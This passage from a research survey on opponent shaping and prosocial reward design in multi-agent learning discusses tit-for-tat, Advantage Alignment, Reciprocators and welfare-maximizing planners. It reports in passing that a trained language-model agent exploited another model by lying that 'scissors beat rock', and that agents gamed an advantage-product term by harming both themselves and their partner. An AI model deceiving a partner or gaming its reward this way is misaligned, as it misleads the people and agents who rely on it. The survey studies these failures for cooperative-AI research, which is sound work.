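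$$\frac{(2+2w)-(3w-1)\,b}{2\eta\,(2-3b)}.$$

The shortfall grows with $b$ at every weight below 3. At $w=1$ it is $1/\eta$ if the shaper forgives nothing and about $1.67/\eta$ if it forgives a third of defections. Leniency reduces the shortfall from each round of teaching, but it prolongs the teaching so much that the total rises.

So a constant weight can leave a shaper exploited when it looks only a little way ahead, because leniency helps immediately, while strictness helps only after the learner has changed. Exploitation is still not the best outcome for a patient shaper. The earlier one-step LOLA update, which made the shaper more generous to defection than to cooperation at $w=1$, is an extreme case of this short-sightedness. The footnote on ShapeLLM does not establish what a shaper with a long horizon would learn under the summed reward, because the equilibrium it describes follows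 from single rounds.

The other altered reward avoids the problem. The shaper still gains a point by punishing a defector, but now loses two by exploiting a cooperator. The extra reward depends on the learner's cooperation, so the shaper gives up none of it by punishing a learner that defects.

Not every game required punishment. In the Stag Hunt, Garcia Segura and colleagues left the shaper's reward unchanged. Two naive learners averaged 1.30 each, and 90% of those runs ended with both hunting hare, the safe option. With a shaper, each agent got about 3.96. A learner that expects its partner to hunt stag has no reason to hunt hare, so a generous shaper risks little in this game.

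### Inequity aversion keeps the threat

Inequity aversion also preserves the shaper's incentive to punish. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the shaper gains 5 points a round by punishing a defector. Its effective weight on the learner's payoff is 1 when it is ahead, as under the summed reward, and $-\tfrac12$ when it is behind.

In the simplified game the learner's average payoff exceeds the shaper's by $4(p-q)$. The two payoffs are equal for every learner only if the shaper always cooperates as often as the learner does, and tit-for-tat is the only policy of this kind that does so. A shaper that strongly dislikes inequality in average payoffs, in either direction, is therefore pushed towards tit-for-tat, which teaches the learner to cooperate even if the shaper doesn't plan to teach.

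But like the angle penalty, inequity aversion adds no reason to leave mutual defection, where the payoffs are already equal. And a penalty for being behind applies whenever the other learner is ahead, even if that learner is merely better placed. For example, some agents in Hughes and colleagues' experiments removed a richer player's apples even though that player had done nothing to be punished for.

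### The Samaritan's dilemma and the rotten kid

A constant weight can trap the shaper in what the economist James Buchanan called the Samaritan's dilemma in 1975. The Samaritan prefers to help whatever the recipient does, but would most like the recipient to work as well. The recipient can count on help either way and stops working. The running game has this structure at $w=1$. The shaper's objective is 6 if both cooperate, 4 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so the shaper does best to cooperate whatever the learner does, and does better when the learner cooperates too. But against a cooperating shaper, the learner gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Buchanan recognized that the Samaritan could do better by withholding help for a time, though this would also hurt the Samaritan. One remedy he considered was to hand the decision to an agent with stricter instructions. The equivalent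 for a shaper is to commit, before the interaction starts, to a policy that punishes defection, rather than deciding afresh each time the learner defects.

Douglas Bernheim and Oded Stark extended the point to repeated dealings in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* (1988). Altruism helps cooperation by reducing a person's temptation to cheat, but it also weakens the punishments that person can credibly threaten. When the second effect is larger, altruists can sustain less cooperation than selfish people would. In the running game, both effects begin at a weight of one third. Above that weight, the shaper no longer wants to exploit a cooperator in a single round, but mutual defection is also no longer a single-round equilibrium, so the shaper loses its simplest credible threat.

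Gary Becker's 1974 rotten-kid theorem appears to contradict this. Becker concluded that a selfish child will act to maximize the family's total income if an altruistic parent shares out money within the family. Suppose the shaper gets an extra 10 points each round and splits the total equally after both agents have moved. If the shaper cooperates and the learner defects, they have 10 and 4, the shaper hands over 3, and each ends with 7. If both cooperate, they have 13 and 3, the shaper hands over 5, and each ends with 8. The learner does better by cooperating, even though it is selfish and the shaper never punishes it.

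The learner cooperates because its share falls when it reduces the total. This works only if the shaper moves last and has enough points to give some away whatever the learner does. Without the 10 extra points, a defecting learner has 4 and the shaper has none, so an equal split would mean taking 2 points from the learner. The shaper also needs a different objective, because with a constant weight $w$, each point it hands over changes its score by $w-1$. It therefore gives nothing when $w$ is below 1 and everything when $w$ is above 1. Becker's parent shares because an extra unit of consumption matters more to whichever of parent and child has less, so the parent's weight on the child in effect changes with the payoffs. In the ordinary running game, the shaper can help only by cooperating, which is worth 3 points to the learner whatever the learner does. Buchanan's recipient learns to rely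 on this kind of help.

### A learner that switches between efficiency and fairness

The closest test of a changing weight against a selfish learner comes from evolutionary game theory. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, designed a rule called fairness-mediated team learning. An agent using it has two objectives, to raise the sum of both payoffs (efficiency) and to reduce the difference between them (fairness). At each learning step it pursues efficiency with probability

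$$\omega = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(u_1-u_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

and fairness otherwise, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the two agents' current payoffs and $\sigma$ is its tolerance for inequality. With $\sigma=0.1$, which McAvoy and colleagues used for their main game, the agent pursues efficiency 61% of the time when the gap is 0.1, 14% when it is 0.2 and about 1% when it is 0.3.

The main game was a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. Each agent's strategy had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. An agent learned by making a small random change to one of these probabilities and keeping it if it improved the agent's current objective, which for a selfish learner was its own payoff.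 Each run began from random strategies and ended once neither agent had accepted a change for 10,000 steps.

With two selfish learners, only about 6% of 100,000 runs ended in mutual cooperation, and the great majority ended in mutual defection. When one of the two used the team-learning rule instead, most runs ended in mutual cooperation, even when the benefit of cooperation was small relative to its cost. The rule also worked when both agents started out always defecting, which two selfish learners never escaped. In that state the payoffs are equal but low, so the team learner pursues efficiency and begins to cooperate occasionally. If the selfish learner exploits this, the gap between their payoffs grows, and the team learner pursues fairness by cooperating less. Eventually the team learner's random search reaches a strategy against which cooperating gives the selfish learner a higher payoff,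 and the selfish learner moves towards cooperation.

McAvoy and colleagues also took the rule apart, with three variants that each faced a selfish learner:

- An agent that valued only efficiency tended to cooperate unconditionally, and the selfish learner defected. This is the summed reward, $w=1$, and it produced the exploitation that the arithmetic predicts.
- An agent that valued only fairness ended up with equal but low payoffs.
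- An agent that combined fairness with its own payoff did about as well as a selfish learner would have.

The last variant resembles inequity aversion, although an inequity-averse agent adds the penalty to its payoff in one sum instead of alternating between objectives. The result still suggests that a preference for equality and a preference for one's own payoff may not be enough to get a learner out of mutual defection. In these runs, escaping it required an agent willing to accept a loss to raise the total payoff.

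In other games, the rule often made outcomes fair as well as efficient. Where taking turns gave the highest total payoff, pairs with one team learner usually learned to do so. But in the Stag Hunt, even two team learners could get stuck hunting hare, because the payoffs there are already equal and neither agent can raise the total alone.

McAvoy and colleagues then tested whether the team-learning rule could spread by simulating a population in which types of learner multiply according to their average payoff after a given number of learning steps. With fewer than about 20 steps, selfish learning won. After about 60, the team-learning rule earned more than the selfish rule against either type of partner, so it took over from a small initial share. A team learner never got more than its selfish partner in any game they studied. The rule spreads because team learners get a decent payoff from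 selfish partners, while selfish learners get very little from each other. It has no such advantage, and cannot spread, in games where selfish learners already reach the highest total payoff together, even if they divide it unfairly.

They compared the model with an experiment in which 60 students played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma without knowing that their opponent was a computer program. Some faced a strongly extortionate program, which kept three quarters of the pair's gains over mutual defection. Others faced a strongly generous one, which bore three quarters of the pair's shortfall from mutual cooperation. In both cases, cooperating more earned the student an extra third of a cent for each extra cent the program earned, so a purely selfish learner should learn to cooperate equally well with either. Both groups cooperated 31.3% of the time in the first three rounds. In the last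 three, students facing the generous program cooperated 85.4% of the time and those facing the extortionate one 33.3%.

The gap was smaller and not statistically significant with milder programs, and it disappeared in an experiment where people knew they were playing a computer. Still, the result matters for shaping. People apparently consider something other than their own payoff as they learn, and extortion that works on a naive learner may fail on people who would rather both players lose than accept an unfair split, at least while they believe they are playing a person.

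The team learner is not an opponent shaper in the strict sense, because it evaluates a change against its partner's current strategy and does not consider how the partner will update. It changes what the partner learns as a by-product of its own preferences. It is an open question whether a shaper with the same two objectives would do better, because it could plan the teaching, or worse, because it could also plan to manipulate the gap that determines which objective it uses.

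### A weight that follows past treatment

Advantage Alignment also reaches a conditional weight, but starts with a shaper that maximizes only its own return. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) assumes that each agent tries to maximize its own return and chooses an action more often the higher the return it expects from that action. The shaper can therefore influence the learner by changing those expectations. If the shaper benefits the learner after the learner has benefited the shaper, the learner comes to expect a higher return from the action it took and repeats it.

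The resulting rule uses advantages. An agent's advantage at a given step is the difference between the return expected after the actions just taken and the return expected before them. Ordinary policy-gradient learning makes an action more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

$$A_{s,t} \;+\; \Bigl(\kappa\gamma\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_{s,k}\Bigr)\,A_{l,t},$$

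where $A_s$ and $A_l$ are the shaper's and the learner's advantages, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\kappa$ sets the strength. (Duque and colleagues write $\beta$ for $\kappa$, which would clash with the coefficient in inequity aversion.) The bracket acts as a weight on the learner's advantage. It is positive when the shaper has recently done better than expected and negative when it has done worse.

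In the running game, for example, suppose both agents have so far cooperated half the time regardless of history, which gives each an expected payoff of 2. Take $\kappa=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and a memory of one round. The last column averages over the learner's current move.

| Who cooperated last round | Shaper's advantage then | Weight on the learner now | Push towards cooperating now |
|---|---|---|---|
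| Both | 1 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Shaper only | −2 | −1.62 | −2.93 |
| Learner only | 2 | 1.62 | 1.93 |
| Neither | −1 | −0.81 | −1.72 |

The shaper learns tit-for-tat, cooperating after the learner cooperates and defecting after it defects. Duque and colleagues found the same pattern in agents trained on 16-round repeated games. They also prove that, under a technical condition on how the policies are parameterized, LOLA's update contains a similar product of the two agents' advantages. On this account, selfish shaping already included conditional treatment of the learner.

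The weight measures surprise, so it vanishes when a learner always defects and the shaper expects it to, because the shaper's advantage is then zero. Duque and colleagues prove more generally that the added term contributes nothing once both agents play equilibrium strategies. The method therefore won't disturb good equilibria, but it also provides no push out of mutual defection once both agents have settled there. Team learning does provide that push, because it always favors a higher total reward.

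The weight also doesn't distinguish between learners. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* gives a formula for more than two agents that multiplies every other agent's advantage by the same sum of the shaper's past advantages. If one learner has just treated the shaper badly, the shaper has a reason to harm all the learners, including any that cooperated.

Duque and colleagues compared Advantage Alignment with the summed reward in a negotiation game, in which two agents divide items that they value differently. Agents trained with PPO on summed rewards did well with each other, but they never learned to retaliate, and ordinary PPO agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation by an agent that always claimed everything. In Commons Harvest, a game much like Harvest, five trained agents shared an orchard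 with two exploiters. The best of ten Advantage Alignment agents scored 1.63 on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an exploiter baseline scores 1, and no other method scored above 0.94. Picking the best of ten runs may make the method look more reliable than it is.

### Testing the summed reward on language models

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to language models in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct as the base model for eight training runs. In their game Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins each round. Each agent has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands determine which agent values each coin at 10 and which values it at 1. Each agent sends a message and then proposes how many coins to keep. If the proposals add up to more than ten, the game scales them down. The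 agents' combined payoff is highest when both are honest about their hands and the one who values the coins more takes them all.

Piche and colleagues trained one group of agents on their own rewards, a second on the sum of both agents' rewards, and a third with Advantage Alignment. They then paired the agents without further training.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff | Total |
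|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55.0 |
| Summed reward | Summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 | 99.8 |
| Summed reward | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 | 68.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 | 56.2 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 | 83.2 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 | 82.0 |

Two agents trained on the summed reward do almost perfectly together, but one paired with a greedy agent gets 17.5, well below the 27.5 that two greedy agents get. Advantage Alignment loses little against the greedy agent. However, its pairing with the greedy agent produces a total of only 56.2, while the exploited agent's pairing produces 68.1, so the exploited agent did better on the summed reward that Piche and colleagues trained it to maximize. The greedy agents in these pairings had stopped learning, and punishing an agent that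 can't change lowers both sides' rewards and teaches nothing. Totals followed the same pattern in a negotiation game without messages, where a fixed cooperative strategy and a fixed greedy one together earned 210, while Advantage Alignment and the greedy strategy earned 168.5.

An agent can recover the reward it loses by punishing another agent only if the other agent is still learning. Piche and colleagues also tested this case by freezing the Advantage Alignment agents and training new agents against them to maximize only the new agents' own reward. The new agents learned to cooperate in Trust-and-Split because cooperation was the best response. By contrast, an agent trained in the same way against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model set to low reasoning effort, learned to exploit that model, in some games by claiming that scissors beat rock.

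This is good evidence that conditional behaviour can lead a selfish learner to cooperate, though the shaper's policy was frozen in the test, so it was no longer shaping. A frozen policy can't plan around the learner's updates or go back on its threats. In that sense it is Buchanan's remedy, which is to hand over the decision in advance. Piche and colleagues did not report the matching run, in which a selfish learner trains against a frozen summed-reward agent. The learner would almost certainly exploit that agent, given how easily the greedy agents exploited the summed-reward agents.

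The method was also fragile. Two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs ended in greedy play. When the strength $\kappa$ was too high, agents learned to increase the product of advantages by making their own advantage negative, which in effect rewarded them for harming both themselves and the other agent. Piche and colleagues used the smallest value that reliably kept training away from greedy outcomes. Training also required access to both agents' rewards, although the trained agents needed only their own observations.

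### Keeping a balance

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* makes the account between the two agents explicit. Its agents, called Reciprocators, estimate how much each action changes the other agent's expected return, compared with what the acting agent would usually have done. Write $I_{l\to s}$ for the learner's influence on the Reciprocator and $I_{s\to l}$ for the reverse. The Reciprocator keeps a running balance and earns an extra reward based on it:

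$$B_t = B_{t-1} + I_{l\to s,t} - I_{s\to l,t}, \qquad \text{reward}_t = B_{t-1}\, I_{s\to l,t}.$$

In the running game, one agent's cooperation is worth 3 points to the other. If both usually cooperate half the time, cooperating has an influence of $1.5$ and defecting has an influence of $-1.5$. Suppose the balance is zero and the Reciprocator cooperates while the learner defects. The balance falls to $-3$, so in the next round the Reciprocator earns 4.5 for defecting and loses 4.5 for cooperating. If it then defects while the learner cooperates, the balance returns to zero and the Reciprocator is no longer rewarded for punishing. A constant weight doesn't respond to past rounds in this way, and inequity aversion does so only if it uses smoothed or total payoffs.

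*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* reports that Reciprocators led selfish naive learners to mutually beneficial behaviour and resisted exploitation by more sophisticated shapers. The method depends on its estimate of what is usual. If the estimate followed the learner's latest behaviour too closely, a learner could defect until defection became the norm and no longer counted in the balance. Reciprocators therefore update the estimate only periodically, using several past episodes.

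The paper argues that agents with purely prosocial rewards, among which it counts inequity-averse agents, cannot regulate the behaviour of less generous ones. This criticism applies to a constant weight used without a long horizon. It applies less well to inequity aversion, because an agent that dislikes having less than others has a motive to punish them. In the Harvest game of Hughes and colleagues, a single such agent restrained a whole group by imposing fines.

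### Concern or reciprocity

Whether a conditional weight still reflects concern for the learner depends on how the shaper treats a learner that can't retaliate. A shaper that only reciprocates has no reason to be kind to a learner that will cooperate however it is treated.

Advantage Alignment does poorly by this standard. Paired with agents that cooperated unconditionally, it scored 44.9 to their 37.1 in Trust-and-Split, and 134 to their 102.7 in the negotiation game without messages. This fits its derivation, in which the learner's advantage counts only as a means of raising the shaper's own return, and Duque and colleagues describe their aim as "self-interested cooperation". The exploitation was partial, and the unconditional cooperators still did better than two greedy agents do. But this restraint comes from training against copies that retaliate, and the objective does not require it.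 The Reciprocators' formula protects unconditional cooperators no more firmly, because a learner that always cooperates, and is expected to, exerts no measured influence and builds up no credit.

McAvoy and colleagues' rule treats such a learner well. It counts any gap that leaves the learner worse off as unfair, and closing that gap by cooperating also raises the total payoff. An inequity-averse shaper with $\beta$ above one quarter also treats the learner well, as does a shaper with ShapeLLM's raised reward for mutual cooperation. Under these objectives, the shaper stops showing concern for a learner that takes advantage of it, but a learner does not have to be dangerous to receive that concern.

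An agent using the team-learning rule gives up payoff to raise the total or make payoffs more equal, and a learner facing it benefits from those preferences whatever their origin. The reasons for building or adopting such an agent may still be self-interested. McAvoy and colleagues picked $\sigma$ in most games by looking for the value that earned the team learner itself the most, and the rule spreads in their model only because its users prosper.

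None of these conditional rules distinguishes a learner that exploits the shaper from one that defects by mistake, has not yet learned to cooperate, or is unable to. The shaper punishes all of them, and punishing a learner that can't change does harm with no benefit. In principle, a shaper with a constant weight and a long horizon would handle these cases better. It would punish only when it expected the benefits of the learner's response to outweigh the harm to both, and would otherwise keep cooperating. But it would need much better forecasts, and a learner that could convincingly appear unable to change would exploit it.

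## Shapers whose whole objective is the learners' welfare

All the shapers so far play the game and receive their own payoffs. A planner instead influences several learners from outside the game by changing their rewards. In the limiting case, it aims only to raise the learners' total payoff, so $u_s$ drops out of the objective $u_s + w\,u_l$.

A shaper that plays the game can't just take the learner's welfare as its whole objective, because it would cooperate unconditionally and the learner would exploit it. A planner doesn't have this problem because the conflict it deals with is between the learners.

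### Paying and fining two learners

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) adds a planner to games between two naive learners. The planner observes both moves and gives each learner an extra reward or penalty. Learner $i$ then follows the gradient of its total payoff, moving from $\theta_i$ to $\theta_i + \eta_i\nabla_i(V_i + V_i^p)$, where $V_i$ is its value from the game and $V_i^p$ is the value of the planner's rewards and penalties.

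The planner wants to raise $V = V_1 + V_2$, which leaves the payments out. The payments don't affect the moves the learners have already made, so $V$ does not depend directly on the planner's parameters $\theta_p$, and an ordinary gradient would be zero. Baumann and colleagues therefore use LOLA's lookahead and maximize the total after both learners' next update. For small steps this gives

$$\Delta\theta_p = \eta_p\sum_i \eta_i\,(\nabla_p\nabla_i V_i^p)^T\,\nabla_i V.$$

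For each learner, the planner's rule multiplies the effect of a change in payments on the learner's next step by the effect of that step on the two learners' combined payoff. Unlike LOLA with welfare-sharing, it has no term for benefiting the learners directly. Because the rule uses the gradient of the combined payoff, the planner still has a reason to act when neither learner can gain by changing alone.

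The prisoner's dilemma in these experiments has the same payoffs as the running example, so a short calculation (not in the paper) can illustrate the rule. Suppose the learners cooperate with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, and the planner controls only a payment $m$ for each act of cooperation. Learner 1 gets $1+3q_2-q_1$ from the game, so its gradient with the payment included is $m-1$. The learners' total payoff from the game is $2+2q_1+2q_2$. Each learner therefore contributes $2\eta$ to the planner's gradient in $m$, which is always positive. The planner keeps raising the payment, and once it exceeds 1, both learners become more likely to cooperate.

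Nothing in this calculation stops the payment from growing. Baumann and colleagues capped each reward or fine at 3 points and reduced the planner's objective by 0.0002 times the size of the expected payments.

They ran each game for 4,000 episodes, with learners that initially cooperated a quarter of the time. In all three games, each player received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. The table gives averages over ten runs.

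| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs of a lone defector and a lone cooperator | 4, 0 | 3.5, 2 | 2, 0 |
| Mutual cooperation without a planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Mutual cooperation with a planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Mutual cooperation 4,000 episodes after the planner stops | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Total payoff without a planner | 2.02 | 5.44 | 2.00 |
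| Total payoff with a planner | 5.98 | 6.00 | 5.96 |
| Mutual cooperation with a planner that can only redistribute | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Mutual cooperation with a planner that estimates values from play | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

The planner nearly tripled the two learners' total in the prisoner's dilemma and Stag Hunt. In Chicken, their total was already close to the 5.5 points they get when one gives way to the other, so the planner could add only about half a point.

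Redistribution worked less well in two of the games, but it should have been enough in all three. If a lone defector has to hand slightly more than one point to the lone cooperator, cooperating becomes the better move whatever the other learner does. The failures therefore look like failures of training, although Baumann and colleagues suggest that Stag Hunt calls for making mutual defection worse and mutual cooperation better, which redistribution can't do. The standard deviation across the ten Stag Hunt runs was 45 percentage points, which is what one would expect if seven runs had succeeded and three had failed completely.

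Most of these results also depend on the planner having access to the learners' exact value functions. When it had to estimate them from play, it distributed 3.31 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 0.77 with the exact functions, and achieved less cooperation.

### What happens when the planner stops

Mutual cooperation survived without the planner in Stag Hunt because neither learner can gain by defecting alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gains a point, so the learners went back to defecting. In Chicken, a lone defector gains half a point, and cooperation partly broke down, with wide variation between runs.

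Even so, maintaining cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma cost the planner less and less. It began by rewarding cooperation. Once both learners usually cooperated, fining the rare defection was cheaper. The threat of a fine kept the learners cooperating, so the planner seldom had to impose one, and the payments per round fell towards zero.

A planner that can pay but not fine, by contrast, would have to give two single-round learners at least one point each, every round, indefinitely, to keep them cooperating in the running game. In theoretical work on steering no-regret learners, whether payments must continue also depends on the setting. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) proves that in some games a mediator must keep its average payment above zero to hold players to its target. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*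 (2026), where the recommended play is close to an equilibrium, the average payment shrinks to zero. Both results concern steering towards a chosen target, which need not be the one with the highest welfare.

### A mechanism trained on whole learning runs

The planner in *Adaptive Mechanism Design* looks only one update ahead. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained an agent they call a mechanism on the entire course of the learners' adaptation. In the inner loop, learners with random starting policies play against a fixed mechanism and improve by gradient ascent. The outer loop adjusts the mechanism's parameters to raise its total return over the inner loop. When the outer loop can't differentiate through the learning process, it tries small random changes to the parameters and moves them towards those that did well. Garcia Segura and colleagues class the method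 with M-FOS, though an M-FOS shaper can change its policy as the learner develops.

Balaguer and colleagues first tested the mechanism as one of two players in 12 repeated matrix games. It maximized its own return in these games, so the tests are examples of selfish shaping. It matched the best alternative, among them tit-for-tat and LOLA, in every game except the prisoner's dilemma, where it did significantly better. The paper reports only the mechanism's returns, so it is unclear whether the mechanism taught the learner faster or gained more at the learner's expense.

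Only their allocation game has a welfare objective. Four participants receive unequal endowments, and participant $i$ invests a fraction $\rho_i$ of its endowment $e_i$ in a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6, and the mechanism divides all of it among the participants. Each participant tries to maximize its share of the pool plus what it kept, while the mechanism's objective is to maximize the participants' average payoff.

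If the mechanism divides the pool equally, a participant gets back only 0.4 of each point it invests, so it does best by investing nothing. If the mechanism divides the pool in proportion to the amounts invested, each point returns 1.6, so the participant does best by investing everything. The proportional rule gives the right incentive, but the trained mechanism still achieved higher welfare in simulation.

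The likely reason is learning speed. Under the proportional rule, the participant's gradient in $\rho_i$ is $0.6\,e_i$, so ten updates with the paper's step size of 0.1 raise the invested fraction by 0.6 for an endowment of 1.0, but by only 0.18 for an endowment of 0.3. A mechanism scored on the whole learning run can gain by making the incentives steeper, even if the participants would eventually reach the same point without the steeper incentives.

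Balaguer and colleagues then tested the trained mechanism on people. They recruited 236 groups of four online, gave the four players endowments of 1.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and paid bonuses based on earnings in the game. Each group played once with equal division, then ten rounds under each of two other mechanisms, in counterbalanced order. The trained mechanism again outperformed the alternatives, which included equal and proportional division.

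This is encouraging but not strong evidence that the method transfers from gradient learners to people. When someone dropped out, the researchers substituted random moves and later excluded those moves from the analysis, which removed 39% of responses. Excluding them can't undo their effect on the people who were still playing. The paper presents the comparison as averaged curves with standard errors and does not state the size of the advantage.

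### Do later planners confirm the early results?

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports the finding that a learned planner can raise the welfare of agents that adapt to it. It also shows that such planners are hard to train. Most of the evidence comes from simulations.

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) already showed this difficulty when it moved the planner to the Coin Game. Over five training runs, the learners cooperated somewhat more than without the planner, but never fully. How much they cooperated varied widely between runs, and learning took more than 100,000 episodes.

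In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Qin, Zou and Wang (2026) trained a planner to maximize average resources in networks of 50 individuals, who tend to copy neighbours with higher payoffs. Cooperators contribute to local pools, the pools grow, and the planner divides them. Cooperation collapsed under equal division, and only about half the population cooperated under proportional division. With the learned planner, nearly everyone cooperated by the end of 200-step tests on networks with a few highly connected members.

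None of eight training runs succeeded when the planner had to learn from scratch, but seven of eight succeeded when it began by imitating simple rules. One of these rules, from *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), shifts between equal and proportional division according to the state of a common pool. That paper trained an allocator to encourage people to replenish the pool.

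A language model can also act as the planner. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li et al., 2025), one model set income taxes for up to 100 simulated workers, who adjusted their hours in response. All the agents used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and learned from the history in their prompts, without changing their parameters. The planner's tax schedule raised the welfare measure by 93% compared with current US federal rates, while a schedule found by searching around the planner's solution raised it by 114%. The planner did much better when workers had more time to adapt, reaching 62% of the best attainable welfare with 8 steps between tax changes and 90% with 128 steps.

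In some related work, the agents adapt to incentives but do not learn in the sense relevant to shaping. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, trained a planner to infer agents' hidden skills and preferences and to maximize the sum of their returns. It beat other reinforcement-learning methods in tax design, team coordination and choosing where to build facilities, but its agents respond according to fixed policies. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, also skip the learning process. Their network changes a game's payoffs so that the predicted equilibrium scores well on a chosen measure, such as total welfare. This avoids looking ahead through many updates, but it does not account for what the agents lose on the way to equilibrium or whether they reach it.

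Theory is ahead of experiment in handling planners that don't know what the agents want. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization*, alternate between probing the agents' preferences and setting incentives based on the current estimate. They prove that the planner's average shortfall against a fully informed planner becomes as small as possible in the long run. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) proves convergence to the social optimum in a class of games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, with an average budget imbalance that shrinks to zero. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, proves a similar welfare guarantee when the planner and a single agent are both learning. These guarantees hold only for agents that respond as the proofs assume.

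### What carries over to a shaper that also plays

A player can create the same incentives as a planner by making its cooperation conditional. If the player cooperates at rate $a$ after the learner cooperates and at rate $b$ after the learner defects, the learner's gradient is $3(a-b)-1$. A planner that pays $m$ for cooperation gives the learner a gradient of $m-1$. Tit-for-tat, for which $a-b=1$, therefore gives the learner the same gradient as a payment of 3, the cap that Baumann and colleagues set.

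A player, though, gives up payoff when it cooperates and, if it cares enough about the learner, lowers its own objective when it punishes. The planner's fines barely affect its objective, because the total excludes them and the cost term is tiny. If its objective counted fines as losses to the learners, the planner would have some of the player's reluctance to punish.

The planner has no payoff in the game, so a learner can't exploit it by defecting against it, but a learner could still exploit its rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner rewarded cooperation while it was rare and stopped once it was common, so a far-sighted learner might defect often enough that the planner keeps rewarding cooperation. The naive learners in the experiments did not plan ahead like this.

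The planner also needs the power to pay or fine, which most players lack. Baumann suggests that a player may sometimes best promote cooperation by helping to set up an institution that acts as a planner. Who controls the institution then matters. In a three-worker version of *LLM Economist*, the workers elected one of themselves to set taxes each year. Two of them repeatedly voted each other into office, and the third got about 25% less utility.

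### How the gains are divided

Even a planner with no interests of its own can produce unequal results if it maximizes only the learners' total reward. This doesn't show up in the prisoner's dilemma, where the highest total, 6, comes with equal payoffs. In Baumann's Coin Game experiment, some runs left one learner with much more reward than the other, and in one run a learner fell far below what it would have got without the planner. Baumann suggests that the planner may have rewarded or fined learners for picking up coins of any colour, so that one learner collected more.

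The total payoff in the allocation game of Balaguer and colleagues has the same indifference, since it equals $\sum_i e_i + 0.6\sum_i \rho_i e_i$ however the mechanism divides the pool. With the endowments used in the human test, the richest participant can add 0.6 to the total and the poorest only 0.18. If the mechanism has to choose whom to encourage, encouraging the richest can raise the total most.

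Sometimes raising the total requires a more equal division. In the networks Qin and colleagues studied, individuals with too few resources can't cooperate at all, so a planner that lets them become poor loses their future contributions. The Gini coefficient runs from 0 for complete equality to nearly 1 when one individual has everything. Their learned planner lowered it to about 0.3, compared with about 0.65 under proportional division. But a planner that maximizes the total protects individuals from poverty only when their poverty would reduce that total.

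A designer can instead make the objective depend on how welfare is distributed among the learners, as Karten and colleagues did by dividing each worker's utility by their income before summing the results. The designer must then choose a standard of fairness, and reasonable standards conflict. Baumann gives the example of two solutions from bargaining theory. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the agents' gains over what they would get without an agreement, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Agents that follow different standards may each see the other's proposal as exploitation, and cooperation can break down even when both know all the payoffs.

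## How the weight is chosen

A designer who adds a prosocial term also has to choose its weight. The designer can train agents at many weights and compare the results, calculate the weights at which incentives change, let the shaper adjust the weight during play, or start from an ethical standard.

### Trying many settings

The published sweeps use ordinary learners, not shapers. McKee and colleagues tested the angle penalty in Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest where a patch of apples never regrows once someone eats its last apple. In 12 populations per game, all agents within a population shared a target angle of 0°, 45° or 90°. In another 80 populations per game, targets varied within each population around a mean between 15° and 75°. The table shows the group's average total return and an equality score, which is 1 when all agents get the same return.

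| Target angle | HarvestPatch, total | HarvestPatch, equality | Cleanup, total | Cleanup, equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° for all | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| 45° for all | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 90° for all | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The best angle depends on the game and on the measure. In HarvestPatch, a target of 90° for everyone produced the most apples, but a few agents collected most of them. Each agent's objective favored the others' rewards, so most agents held back while a few specialized in taking the apples. A target of 45° divided the apples almost equally but produced less than half as many. In Cleanup, a target of 45° did hardly better than selfishness.

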